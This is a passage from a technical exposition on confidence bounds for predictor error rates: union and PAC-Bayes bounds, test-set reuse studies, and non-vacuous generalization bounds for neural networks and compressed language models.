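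where $\hat R$ is now the test error on $m$ examples and kl is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The binomial tail bound is the largest error rate at which the chance of seeing so few mistakes would still be at least $\delta$. For a filter that makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test messages, the 95% upper limits are 6.2% from Hoeffding, about 5.6% from Chernoff and 5.4% from the binomial tail.

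None of these formulas is valid for a predictor's error on its own training data. For example, if 1,000 filters label messages by independent coin flips, each has a population risk of 50%. For any one filter, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most a 5% chance of a training error below 48.8% on 10,000 messages. But the lowest of the 1,000 training errors is typically about 48.4%, and it falls below 48.8% on about 99.9% of training sets. An engineer who picked the filter with the lowest error and used the formula for a single filter would nearly always get a false bound.

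### Choosing among many predictors

The earlier proof of uniform convergence for a finite class already corrected for the choice, and its second step is known as the union bound. If the engineer allows each of $M$ predictors a failure probability of $\delta/M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every predictor in the class satisfies

$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

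Alquier attributes the $\log M$ to having to learn which of $M$ predictors is best. It grows slowly with $M$, so with 10,000 messages and 95% confidence, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points for one filter, 2.2 for a thousand, 2.9 for a million and 3.4 for a billion. The formula doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the filter, so it covers the one with the lowest training error.

Nothing requires the shares to be equal. Give each predictor a weight $\pi(f)$ before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow $f$ a failure probability of $\delta\,\pi(f)$. The total is still at most $\delta$, and the bound becomes

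$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{\pi(f)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Predictors with large weights get tight bounds, but they can't all have large weights. Unequal weights make the union bound work for an infinite class, where equal shares fail, as long as the engineer can list the predictors.

The program lengths $|f|$ from the previous section give natural weights $\pi(f) = 2^{-|f|}$. These add up to at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, because no program is the beginning of another. The term $\log(1/\pi(f))$ is then $|f|\log 2$. For 60,000 training examples, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, the allowances at 95% confidence are as follows.

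| Length of description | Allowance for the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 bits | 7.6 points |
| 10,000 bits | 24 points |
| 100,000 bits | 76 points |
| 3.2 million bits | 430 points |

The last row is for 100,000 weights stored at 32 bits each. Its bound on the error rate is above 100%, so it is vacuous. Even with no training errors, the bound becomes vacuous at about 173,000 bits, or 1.7 bits per weight.

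Two engineers with different programming languages will get different bounds for the same predictor. Both bounds are valid as long as each engineer chose the language before seeing the data, though a bad choice makes the bound looser.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A continuous distribution over a network's parameters gives probability zero to any exact setting, so the weight $\pi(f)$ on each predictor is zero and $\log(1/\pi(f))$ is infinite. One solution is to round the parameters. Another is to use PAC-Bayes, which bounds the average risk over a distribution of predictors.

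There are two distributions. The prior $\pi$ is one that the engineer fixes without looking at the data. The posterior $\rho$ can depend on the data in any way at all. For example, $\rho$ might be a Gaussian cloud centred on the trained weights. Alquier proves that, for any $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every $\rho$ satisfies

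$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[R(f)] \le \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\rho}[\hat R(f)] + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi) + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the average population risk of predictors drawn from $\rho$. The first term on the right is their average training error, which the engineer can compute or estimate by drawing many of them. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi)$ measures how far $\rho$, which the engineer chose using the data, is from the prior $\pi$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the last two terms.

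The proof has three steps:

1. For each fixed $f$, Hoeffding's inequality says that $e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}$ has a mean of at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ over training sets. The prior doesn't depend on the training set, so the same is true after averaging over $f$ drawn from $\pi$.
2. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average over $\pi$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$ on the actual training set.
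3. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan says that for any bounded function $h$ and any $\rho$, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[h] \le \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi) + \log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^h]$. Setting $h = \lambda(R-\hat R)$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives the theorem.

The third step replaces the union bound. It goes from an average over the prior, which the engineer can control, to an average over whatever $\rho$ the algorithm produced, and adds the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the class is finite and $\rho$ puts all its probability on one predictor $f$, the divergence is $\log(1/\pi(f))$. If the prior also gives all $M$ predictors equal weight and $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\log(M/\delta)}$, the theorem reduces to the union bound.

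Choosing $\lambda$ badly costs something, but not much. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 693, which corresponds to 1,000 bits, the best $\lambda$ is about 18,300 and gives the same 7.6 points as before. If the engineer guessed half or double that value, the allowance would be 9.5 points. Foong and colleagues discuss a version that has no $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat R],\, \mathbb{E}_\rho[R]\big) \le \frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\pi) + \log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

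Averaging over a cloud of networks can be much cheaper than describing one network exactly. Take a single weight with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the posterior for that weight is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.3, or 3.3 bits, compared with 32 bits for storing the weight exactly. When the weights are independent under both distributions, the costs add up. A network that still has a low training error after someone adds noise to its weights therefore gets a tighter bound than one that needs every weight to be precise. (The next section looks at the figures that researchers have obtained for real networks.)

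Despite its name, the posterior in the theorem needn't come from Bayes' rule, and the bound holds even if the engineer doesn't believe the prior. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may not use.

Because the bound averages over $\rho$, it applies to a randomized predictor that draws a new network from $\rho$ for each message. It doesn't directly cover the single network at the centre of $\rho$, which is usually the one people want to use.

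### Why not just hold out some data?

If the goal is only to get an interval, a held-out set is simpler and usually gives a tighter one. Someone with 60,000 images who trains on 50,000 and tests on the other 10,000 gets an interval of plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, however complicated the predictor is. To get an equally narrow interval from the training error on all 60,000 images, the predictor would have to be describable in no more than about 27 bits.

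One argument for bounding the gap anyway is that every example can go into training, which matters most when examples are scarce. Suppose the engineer has 60 examples and holds out 30. The predictor then trains on only 30, and even if it makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its population risk is 9.5%.

Foong and colleagues tested whether PAC-Bayes bounds do better with such small samples. They used artificial classification problems with one-dimensional inputs, and trained a system to choose the learning algorithm, prior and form of bound that would make the guarantees as tight as possible. The PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test-set bound, but the binomial tail bound still gave better guarantees.

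The extra term in the PAC-Bayes bound explains part of the difficulty. If $\rho$ equals $\pi$, the algorithm has learned nothing from the data and the KL divergence is zero, so the bound ought to be as good as a test-set bound. But compared with the Chernoff bound, it has an additional $\log(2\sqrt n)/n$ on the right-hand side. With 30 examples and 90% confidence, this term roughly doubles the right-hand side. With 60,000 examples it hardly matters, but there is then enough data to set some aside as a test set.

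Another argument for the bound is that it can help to choose the predictor, although a held-out set can do this too. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every $\rho$ at once, so it still holds for the $\rho$ that the engineer picks to minimize it. Alquier shows that this minimizer is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior probability of each predictor by $e^{-\lambda\hat R(f)}$ and rescales. This favours predictors with low training errors, more strongly for larger $\lambda$. With a held-out set, comparing 1,000 candidates on 10,000 messages widens the interval from 1.4 points to 2.3, which is still much narrower than the 7.6 points for a 1,000-bit predictor.

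The best argument for proving a bound is probably that it may explain why a predictor works. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a test set can show after the fact that a classifier has generalized, but not whether there was reason to expect it. A proof that predictors with short descriptions have small gaps gives such a reason. A tighter bound explains more. If the real gap is half a point, a bound of 7.6 points rules out severe overfitting but leaves most of the success unexplained, and a vacuous bound explains nothing. Dive into Deep Learning says that guarantees covering every network of a given design might require trillions of examples, though thousands are often enough in practice. Practitioners therefore tend to rely on test sets.

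### Used and rebuilt test sets

The interval from a test set assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the predictor. Real test sets rarely meet this condition, because researchers reuse popular ones for years.

If the engineer lists $k$ filters in advance and tests them all, the union bound is enough. For 20 filters and 10,000 messages, it widens the interval from 1.4 points to 1.8. But researchers usually design the next model after seeing the last one's score, so the list isn't fixed in advance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) notes that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly in this case, even if the test examples stay hidden, because the scores reveal information about them.

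In the worst case, repeated test scores can reveal every label in the test set. Someone who can submit any list of labels for 10,000 test emails and see the exact error rate can change one label at a time and see whether the error rises or falls. After at most 10,001 submissions, that person knows all the correct labels and can submit a "filter" that has zero test error but has learned nothing about spam.

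The ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, shows how heavily a test set can be reused. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's interval for a single entry is plus or minus 14 points. An interval that covers 10,000 entries at once would be plus or minus 25 points if the entries were fixed in advance. The error could be even larger if entrants used earlier scores to design later entries.

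In practice, reusing test sets has done much less damage than these worst cases. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image datasets whose test sets researchers had reused heavily. It built new test sets by repeating the original procedures for collecting images. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost exactly the same order. A one-point lead over another model on the old test set became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet.

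If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old test sets, the later improvements should have shrunk or vanished on new images. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. This eases the worry about reusing test sets, but not the worry about relying on confidence intervals. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, which gives an interval of plus or minus 1.4 points, but accuracy fell by far more than that on the new images, apparently because they came from a different distribution despite a careful attempt to match the original.

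In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, but the final ranking uses private scores computed on separate data. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the results of both studies as deeply surprising. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, warns that contestants can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Some of its examples are the competitions with the largest average differences between public and private scores, so they show that the problem occurs but not that it is common.

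Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much reported accuracy rises when researchers choose hyperparameters on the test set instead of a validation set. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings of the hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate, and here also the random seed) and picked the best setting once by validation score and once by test score. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

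When every model had this advantage, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places across the five benchmarks, and the differences within those pairs were well below the variation between runs. When only one model had it, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. The search was also mild, since it drew each of the 30 settings independently at random. Fregonara and colleagues say that methods which learn from earlier scores could inflate the results more.

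Most of this evidence is about how models rank, but a confidence interval estimates the error itself. If every model's measured accuracy is two points too high, the best model still ranks first, but every interval is centred on the wrong value.

One explanation for the mild effects is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them give far fewer than a thousand separate chances for a model to score well by luck. Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, again based on description length. A researcher may see hundreds of scores, but the final model might depend on them only through a few choices that fit in a short message. The bound for short descriptions would then apply to the reused data.

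In one experiment, AI agents built on Claude worked to improve models on eight data sets. A second agent then tried to reproduce each result from a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), without access to the validation data. For 38 of 41 models, the copy's validation score was no more than 5% worse, in relative terms, than the original's. The resulting confidence interval is wide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for an arbitrary 32-token message is about 20 percentage points. It also applies only to the second agent's model, not the original.

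Their other experiment gives usable intervals. The agent learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. With a limit of 50 attempts and 7 improvements, there are about 14 million possible records of when the improvements came. Given the training data, the record determines the seventh model, so that model is effectively chosen from a list of 14 million. The union bound then gives an interval of plus or minus 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples, compared with 2.4 points for the first model. A sharper version based on the binomial distribution gave 0.6 to 2.5 points in the five classification tasks. Results on validation data and fresh data differed by at most 1.9 points, always within the intervals. The agents also did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

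When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, 38 of 102 models had validation results more than 10% better than their results on fresh data. None of those 38 could be reproduced from a short summary, while 58 of the other 64 could. In all these experiments, the language model might have seen some of the validation data during its own training, whereas the bounds assume that it hadn't.

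### Can anyone check the sampling assumption?

Every interval so far depends on the assumption that the training data, the test data and future data are independent draws from one distribution. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object that such assumptions "cannot be verified even in principle". An engineer can check the size of a sample or the difference between two error rates, but the distribution behind them is a theoretical construct that nobody observes. They also complain that people use "out-of-distribution" to explain both why a model failed and why it did surprisingly well.

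Their alternative is to compare two actual data sets, $S_{\text{in}}$ for training and $S_{\text{out}}$ for later use. A generalization bound then has the form

$$L(S_{\text{out}}, f) \le L(S_{\text{in}}, f) + \mathrm{dissim}(S_{\text{out}}, S_{\text{in}}),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on a data set and the last term measures how different the two sets are. The inequality involves no probability. Assumptions about sampling come in afterwards, to say when the last term is likely to be small.

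One of their results concerns the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Remove one example, retrain, test on the missing example, and repeat for all $n$. If the two classes are separable, the fraction of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{r^2}{n\gamma^2},$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest input vector and $\gamma$ is the margin. With 10,000 messages, $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, at most 1% of the left-out messages are misclassified. This is a fact about those 10,000 messages, wherever they came from. If they are also independent draws from one distribution, averaging the inequality gives a bound on expected population risk that matches the best possible rate. Raginsky and Recht credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis with proving the leave-one-out result in 1974, though they had started from random sampling.

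This separates the two kinds of claim, but it doesn't give the engineer an interval for next month's mail without further assumptions, because calculating the dissimilarity requires $S_{\text{out}}$, which hasn't arrived yet. Raginsky and Recht accept that any claim about new data needs some assumption about that data. They also say that PAC-Bayes bounds, and some uniform convergence bounds, have no straightforward version without probability. For PAC-Bayes, this is because the first step of the proof is already an average over random training sets.

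The objection is weaker when the engineer controls the sampling. Suppose a company has an archive of a million labelled messages and picks 10,000 at random to test a filter. Because the company picks at random, Hoeffding's inequality holds for the filter's error rate on the archive, even if spammers changed their tactics every week while the company was collecting the messages. The company only has to verify that its random number generator works. But the interval applies only to the archive, and extending it to future messages requires the assumption that Raginsky and Recht object to. Past data can be evidence against that assumption, for instance if this month's error rate is far above last month's, but no amount of it can establish that the assumption is true.

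### What the 95% refers to

If the sampling assumption holds, the 95% describes the method, not the probability that one particular interval is right. If many engineers each collected their own sample and computed an interval in the same way, we would expect at least 95% of the intervals to contain the population risk of the predictor in question.

The difference matters when the engineer has other information about the risk. Suppose double labelling has shown that the Bayes risk of the spam problem is at least 2.9%, but an unusually lucky training set gives an upper limit of 2.5% for the filter's population risk. The method is still valid at 95% confidence, but this limit is certainly wrong. To calculate the probability that the risk lies in a given range, the engineer would need to assign a prior probability to each possible value of the risk and update it on the data. The prior in a PAC-Bayes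 bound can't be used for this, because it only distributes the allowances among predictors.

Alquier writes the end result of such a calculation as

$$\mathbb{P}_S\big(R(\hat f) \le 0.12\big) \ge 0.99,$$

where the subscript $S$ shows that the probability is over training samples. Strictly, the 0.12 also comes from the sample and would change with it. The guarantee requires the engineer to fix the confidence level, the prior and the method beforehand. An engineer who computes five different 95% bounds and reports the lowest has a guarantee of only 75%, by the union bound again.

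Within those limits, the engineer can rely on the number without knowing the distribution or how the algorithm searched the class. But, as Alquier points out, the engineer can't tell from a certificate of 12% whether more data would lower the error or whether 12% is already the best the class can do. Answering that question takes what Alquier calls an oracle bound, which compares $R(\hat f)$ with $\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)$. An oracle bound can show how quickly the excess risk shrinks, but it doesn't give the engineer a numerical limit on the error rate, because it contains the unknown best risk.

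## How tight are the intervals for real neural networks?

The intervals are quite loose. A bound computed from the training data alone is usually several times larger than the network's actual error, and it often applies to a randomized or compressed version of the network. Bounds that depend only on the hypothesis class are looser still, and for large networks they are vacuous.

### Networks that fit random labels

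Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can get them right only by memorizing them. Both runs used the same settings and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each small batch of examples. The table shows results without regularization techniques such as penalties on large weights.

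| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.8% | 14 points |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% | 90 points |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.5% | 59.8% | 40 points |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% | 95 points |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on test images than guessing among the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 or the 1,000 of ImageNet. Memorizing the random labels took only a few times longer than ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images of random noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted all of them, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

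CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels form a valid data distribution, on which every classifier has a population risk of 90%. The small Inception network makes no training errors on them, so its gap is 90 points. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size has the same value for random and true labels, so it must be at least 90 points to hold for the random ones. For the network trained on true labels, such a bound allows an error of 90%, which is no better than guessing, although that network's test error is 14%.

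Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of the size of a class, fails for the same reason. With two classes coded as −1 and +1, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\right],$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are random labels. This is the random-label experiment written as a formula. If some network in the class fits every random labelling, the complexity is 1, the highest possible value. Uniform stability, a strict condition on how much one example can change the learned predictor, doesn't help either. It is a property of the algorithm that has to hold whatever the labels are, and the algorithm was the same in both runs.

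Regularization might seem to be what keeps ordinary networks simple. But Inception v3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels with two common regularizers switched on, and the small Inception network lost only about 3 points of test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all of them switched off. (There was one exception. A small version of the AlexNet network could not fit random labels when training penalized large weights.)

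*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the set of predictors that training can reach isn't simple. If it were, the gap between training error and population risk would be small. The networks trained on random labels were bound to have high population risk, so they would also have had high training error, but their training error was almost zero.

The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights. SGD might find a simple predictor when the labels are true and a complicated one when they are random. A bound that measured the complexity of the individual predictor could then be small for true labels and large for random ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a measure by which these enormous networks are simple. They also gave a reason to doubt that the most obvious candidate, the size of the weights, is such a measure. A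 kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on many derived features, fitted the MNIST digits exactly and had a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the test error but raised the norm of the weights from 220 to 390.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists nevertheless developed several bounds based on the size of the weights. Apart from constants and factors for the network's shape, a typical one from 2017 has the form

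$$\frac{\text{product of layer norms}\times\text{relative distance from initialization}}{\text{margin}\times\sqrt n}.$$

A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The distance is how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values, and the margin is how far the correct class's score exceeds the next highest score.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change with the amount of data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, stopping when the network classified 99% of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. But the product of layer norms grew in proportion to $n$, so the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$ despite the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. At these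 rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the test error by a factor of 3.3 and increase the bound by a factor of at least 6.6.

A bound that is too large can still be informative if it rises and falls with the real error, but these bounds moved in the opposite direction. The networks in this experiment updated their weights after every example, and this problem was less severe with larger batches. Still, a good explanation of the gap shouldn't depend so heavily on the batch size.

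### Flipping the noise

Nagarajan and Kolter blamed uniform convergence itself and constructed a problem in which it provably fails. Each input has two parts. The first is a signal, $x_1 = 2yu$, where $y$ is the label (−1 or +1) and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The second, $x_2$, is $D$-dimensional Gaussian noise, independent of the label, with variance $32/D$ in each dimension.

The predictor is linear, with weights that start at zero. One gradient step on each training example gives

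$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_{2,i}.$$

The signal weights $w_1$ are exactly right, and the noise weights $w_2$ record the noise in the training set. The predictor classifies an example correctly if the score $y(w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. With 10,000 training examples and 10 million noise dimensions, the typical scores are as follows.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
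|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise flipped | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The noise in a training example matches the record of it in $w_2$, which adds the squared length of the noise vector, about 32. The noise in a new example has no match there and contributes very little. The predictor therefore makes no training errors, and its population risk is about 0.004%. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the predictor misclassifies all of them.

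The flipped training set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero. A uniform convergence bound with confidence $1-\delta$ may fail on a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every predictor. Avoiding the problem would require excluding one member of nearly every pair of original and flipped sets, or about half of all training sets. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, both members of some pair remain. The predictor learned from one member of that pair has almost no population risk but an error of 100% on the other member, so the bound must be close to 100%.

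This argument covers even the tightest form of uniform convergence, in which the class contains only predictors that the algorithm would return and their population risks are all tiny, so finding a better norm would not help. The argument is consistent with the theorem that learnable classification problems have uniform convergence, because that theorem is about a fixed class and all distributions, while this argument uses one distribution for each sample size and lets the number of dimensions grow with the sample size.

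The same thing happened in a trained neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.1. As the number of training points $n$ increased from 4,000 to 65,000, the network's test error fell like $n^{-0.5}$. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these moved points wrong at every sample size. Its decision boundary was roughly right almost everywhere but bulged around each training point. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and intricate on a small one.

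### Two ways round the construction

An upper limit on the error rate only requires that population risk be no more than $B$ above training error. In the construction, uniform convergence fails because a good predictor's error on the flipped data is far above its population risk. A one-sided bound could therefore avoid this failure, as Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge. Such a bound would be easy to state here, since nearly every predictor that the algorithm returns has a tiny population risk, but using that fact to prove the bound would assume the conclusion. They also show that the existing PAC-Bayes bounds, though usually stated as one-sided, become nearly vacuous in their examples too, and they know of no easy way to make the standard tools purely one-sided.

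Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, instead apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. They choose a surrogate $Q$ that behaves much like $\hat f$ but depends less on the training data, and split the expected gap into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)] = \mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-R(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat R(Q)-\hat R(\hat f)].$$

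Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term, the surrogate's own gap. Other arguments deal with the differences between the two predictors.

Their example is a simplified version of the flipped-noise problem. The inputs are strings of bits, and the label says whether at most half of the bits are 1. The learned predictor is wrong only on the opposites of its training strings, which have every bit flipped. With 40 bits and 10,000 training strings, its population risk is at most one in 100 million. But it mislabels almost all of those opposites, so uniform convergence over the learned predictors fails.

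The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. Its population risk still equals the original's on average, but it rarely errs on the opposite strings. The formula of Negrea and colleagues bounds the expected gap of the original predictor by 0.2 percentage points for $k = 25$ and by 7 points for $k = 20$. If the surrogate discards everything, the argument becomes circular, because the surrogate's gap is zero and bounding the last term is as hard as the original problem.

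So uniform convergence can still be part of an explanation in these cases, but the surrogate is hard to find. Negrea and colleagues could write one down because they knew exactly how the predictor depended on the data. They did the same for a linear regression problem by removing the noise from the labels. For a network trained on photographs, nobody knows which information to remove.

### A randomized network

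The first useful generalization bounds for networks with far more weights than examples came from PAC-Bayes. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, started from the idea that SGD finds good weights surrounded by many others that are nearly as good. If so, a wide distribution over weights around the trained ones should have a low average training error and a small KL divergence from the prior.

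They turned the MNIST digits into a two-class problem, 0–4 against 5–9, with 55,000 training images, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network with SGD until it makes almost no training errors.
2. Take a Gaussian prior centred on the network's random starting weights, which don't depend on the data.
3. Take a Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
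4. Use gradient descent to adjust the centre and all the variances so as to minimize the bound.

The width of the prior came from a fixed list, and a union bound accounted for that choice. For a network with 471,000 weights and one hidden layer of 600 units, the final bound on the error rate was 16.1%, at 96.5% confidence.

Like any PAC-Bayes bound, this one covers the randomized network, not the original. The randomized network had a training error of 2.8% and a test error of 3.4%, so its measured gap was 0.6 points, while the bound allowed a gap of up to 13.3 points. The original network had a lower test error, 1.8%. Across six architectures with up to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, and the randomized networks' test errors ranged from 3.2% to 3.5%.

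The KL divergence for the 600-unit network was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. That is 0.016 bits per weight, so by this measure the network is far simpler than its number of weights suggests. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network of the same size on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound became vacuous. Their bound therefore distinguishes the network that learned from the one that memorized, which class-based bounds fail to do. But it still gives a poor interval compared with the 10,000 test images, which put an upper limit of about 2.3% on the original network's error.

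Later researchers have tightened PAC-Bayes bounds by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest. The resulting bounds are valid, but the data used to compute them serves much the same purpose as a held-out set.

### Compressed language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the log loss on the token that came next. Bounds are harder to prove for these models because the loss has no upper limit, neighbouring tokens aren't independent, and the models can have billions of weights.

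In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used the bound for predictors with short descriptions. They treated each document as one example so that the examples could be independent. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so no token has a probability below $\alpha/V$. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss can't exceed 19 bits.

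The model must also have a very short description. Suppose there are 8 million training documents and the engineer wants an allowance of at most 5 bits per token, compared with the loss of 15.6 bits from guessing uniformly. The description can then be no longer than about 1.6 million bits, which is 0.016 bits per weight for a model with 100 million weights. Lotfi and colleagues got descriptions this short by restricting the training. Their method, SubLoRA, writes the change in each large weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. It generates the entries of the thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers through a fixed random projection, so only that list has to be described.

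The resulting bounds were better than random guessing for models with more than 800 million parameters, and improved with model size. But they apply to the smoothed, compressed model, which predicts much worse than an ordinary one. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on the earlier paper, write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that compression by a factor of more than 100 "cripples model performance".

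Counting tokens instead of documents gives many more examples and so requires less compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) introduced this approach, and Finzi and colleagues tightened the bounds. However, these bounds apply to the expected loss if we kept every context in the training data and redrew only the token that follows it. This resembles in-sample error in regression, which uses old inputs and new labels, so the bounds don't directly cover new documents.

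For a model with $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each and trained on $D$ tokens, the bound of Finzi and colleagues on this risk is

$$\hat R + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt C + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap}, \qquad C \approx \frac{N}{D}\,b\log 2.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, $\sqrt{2C}$ is the amount smoothing adds to the bound, and the quantization gap is the increase in training loss from storing each weight in only $b$ bits. With their typical values for 20 training tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, the four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), for a total of 1.8.

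The training loss is around 2 nats and the bound is about 3.8, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. The original model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 7 equally likely tokens, while the bound allows for 45. The actual train-test gap in this kind of training is extremely small by comparison. The bound again applies to an altered model, smoothed and rounded to 3 bits per weight, though the alteration is much milder than SubLoRA's.

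More data per weight would make the bound tighter: with 200 tokens per weight instead of 20, and the other values unchanged, the total would fall from 1.8 nats to about 0.4. Finzi and colleagues keep the ratio at 20 and study the effect of size using the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Larger models have tighter bounds because their losses vary less and rise less when their weights are rounded.

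The table compares these bounds with an ordinary test set.

| Source | Certified predictor | Bound | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 600 hidden units | Randomized network | 16.1% error | 3.4% test error |
| Dziugaite and Roy, two layers of 1,200 units | Randomized network | 22.3% error | 3.5% test error |
| Finzi and colleagues, typical values | Smoothed 3-bit language model | 3.8 nats on redrawn tokens | About 2 nats training loss, original model |
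| 10,000 test images, 600 hidden units | The trained network itself | 2.3% error | 1.8% test error |

In *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) object that compression bounds don't cover the network people use. They report non-vacuous bounds for unaltered image classifiers, including ones trained on ImageNet. Their method treats SGD as a continuous random process and uses the roughness of its path to estimate how much of the hypothesis class training can reach. They justify the continuous approximation for small learning rates and estimate the roughness from measured gradients. This is a weaker kind of guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound because it depends on this model of training as well as on the sampling assumption.

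### No bound can be tight everywhere

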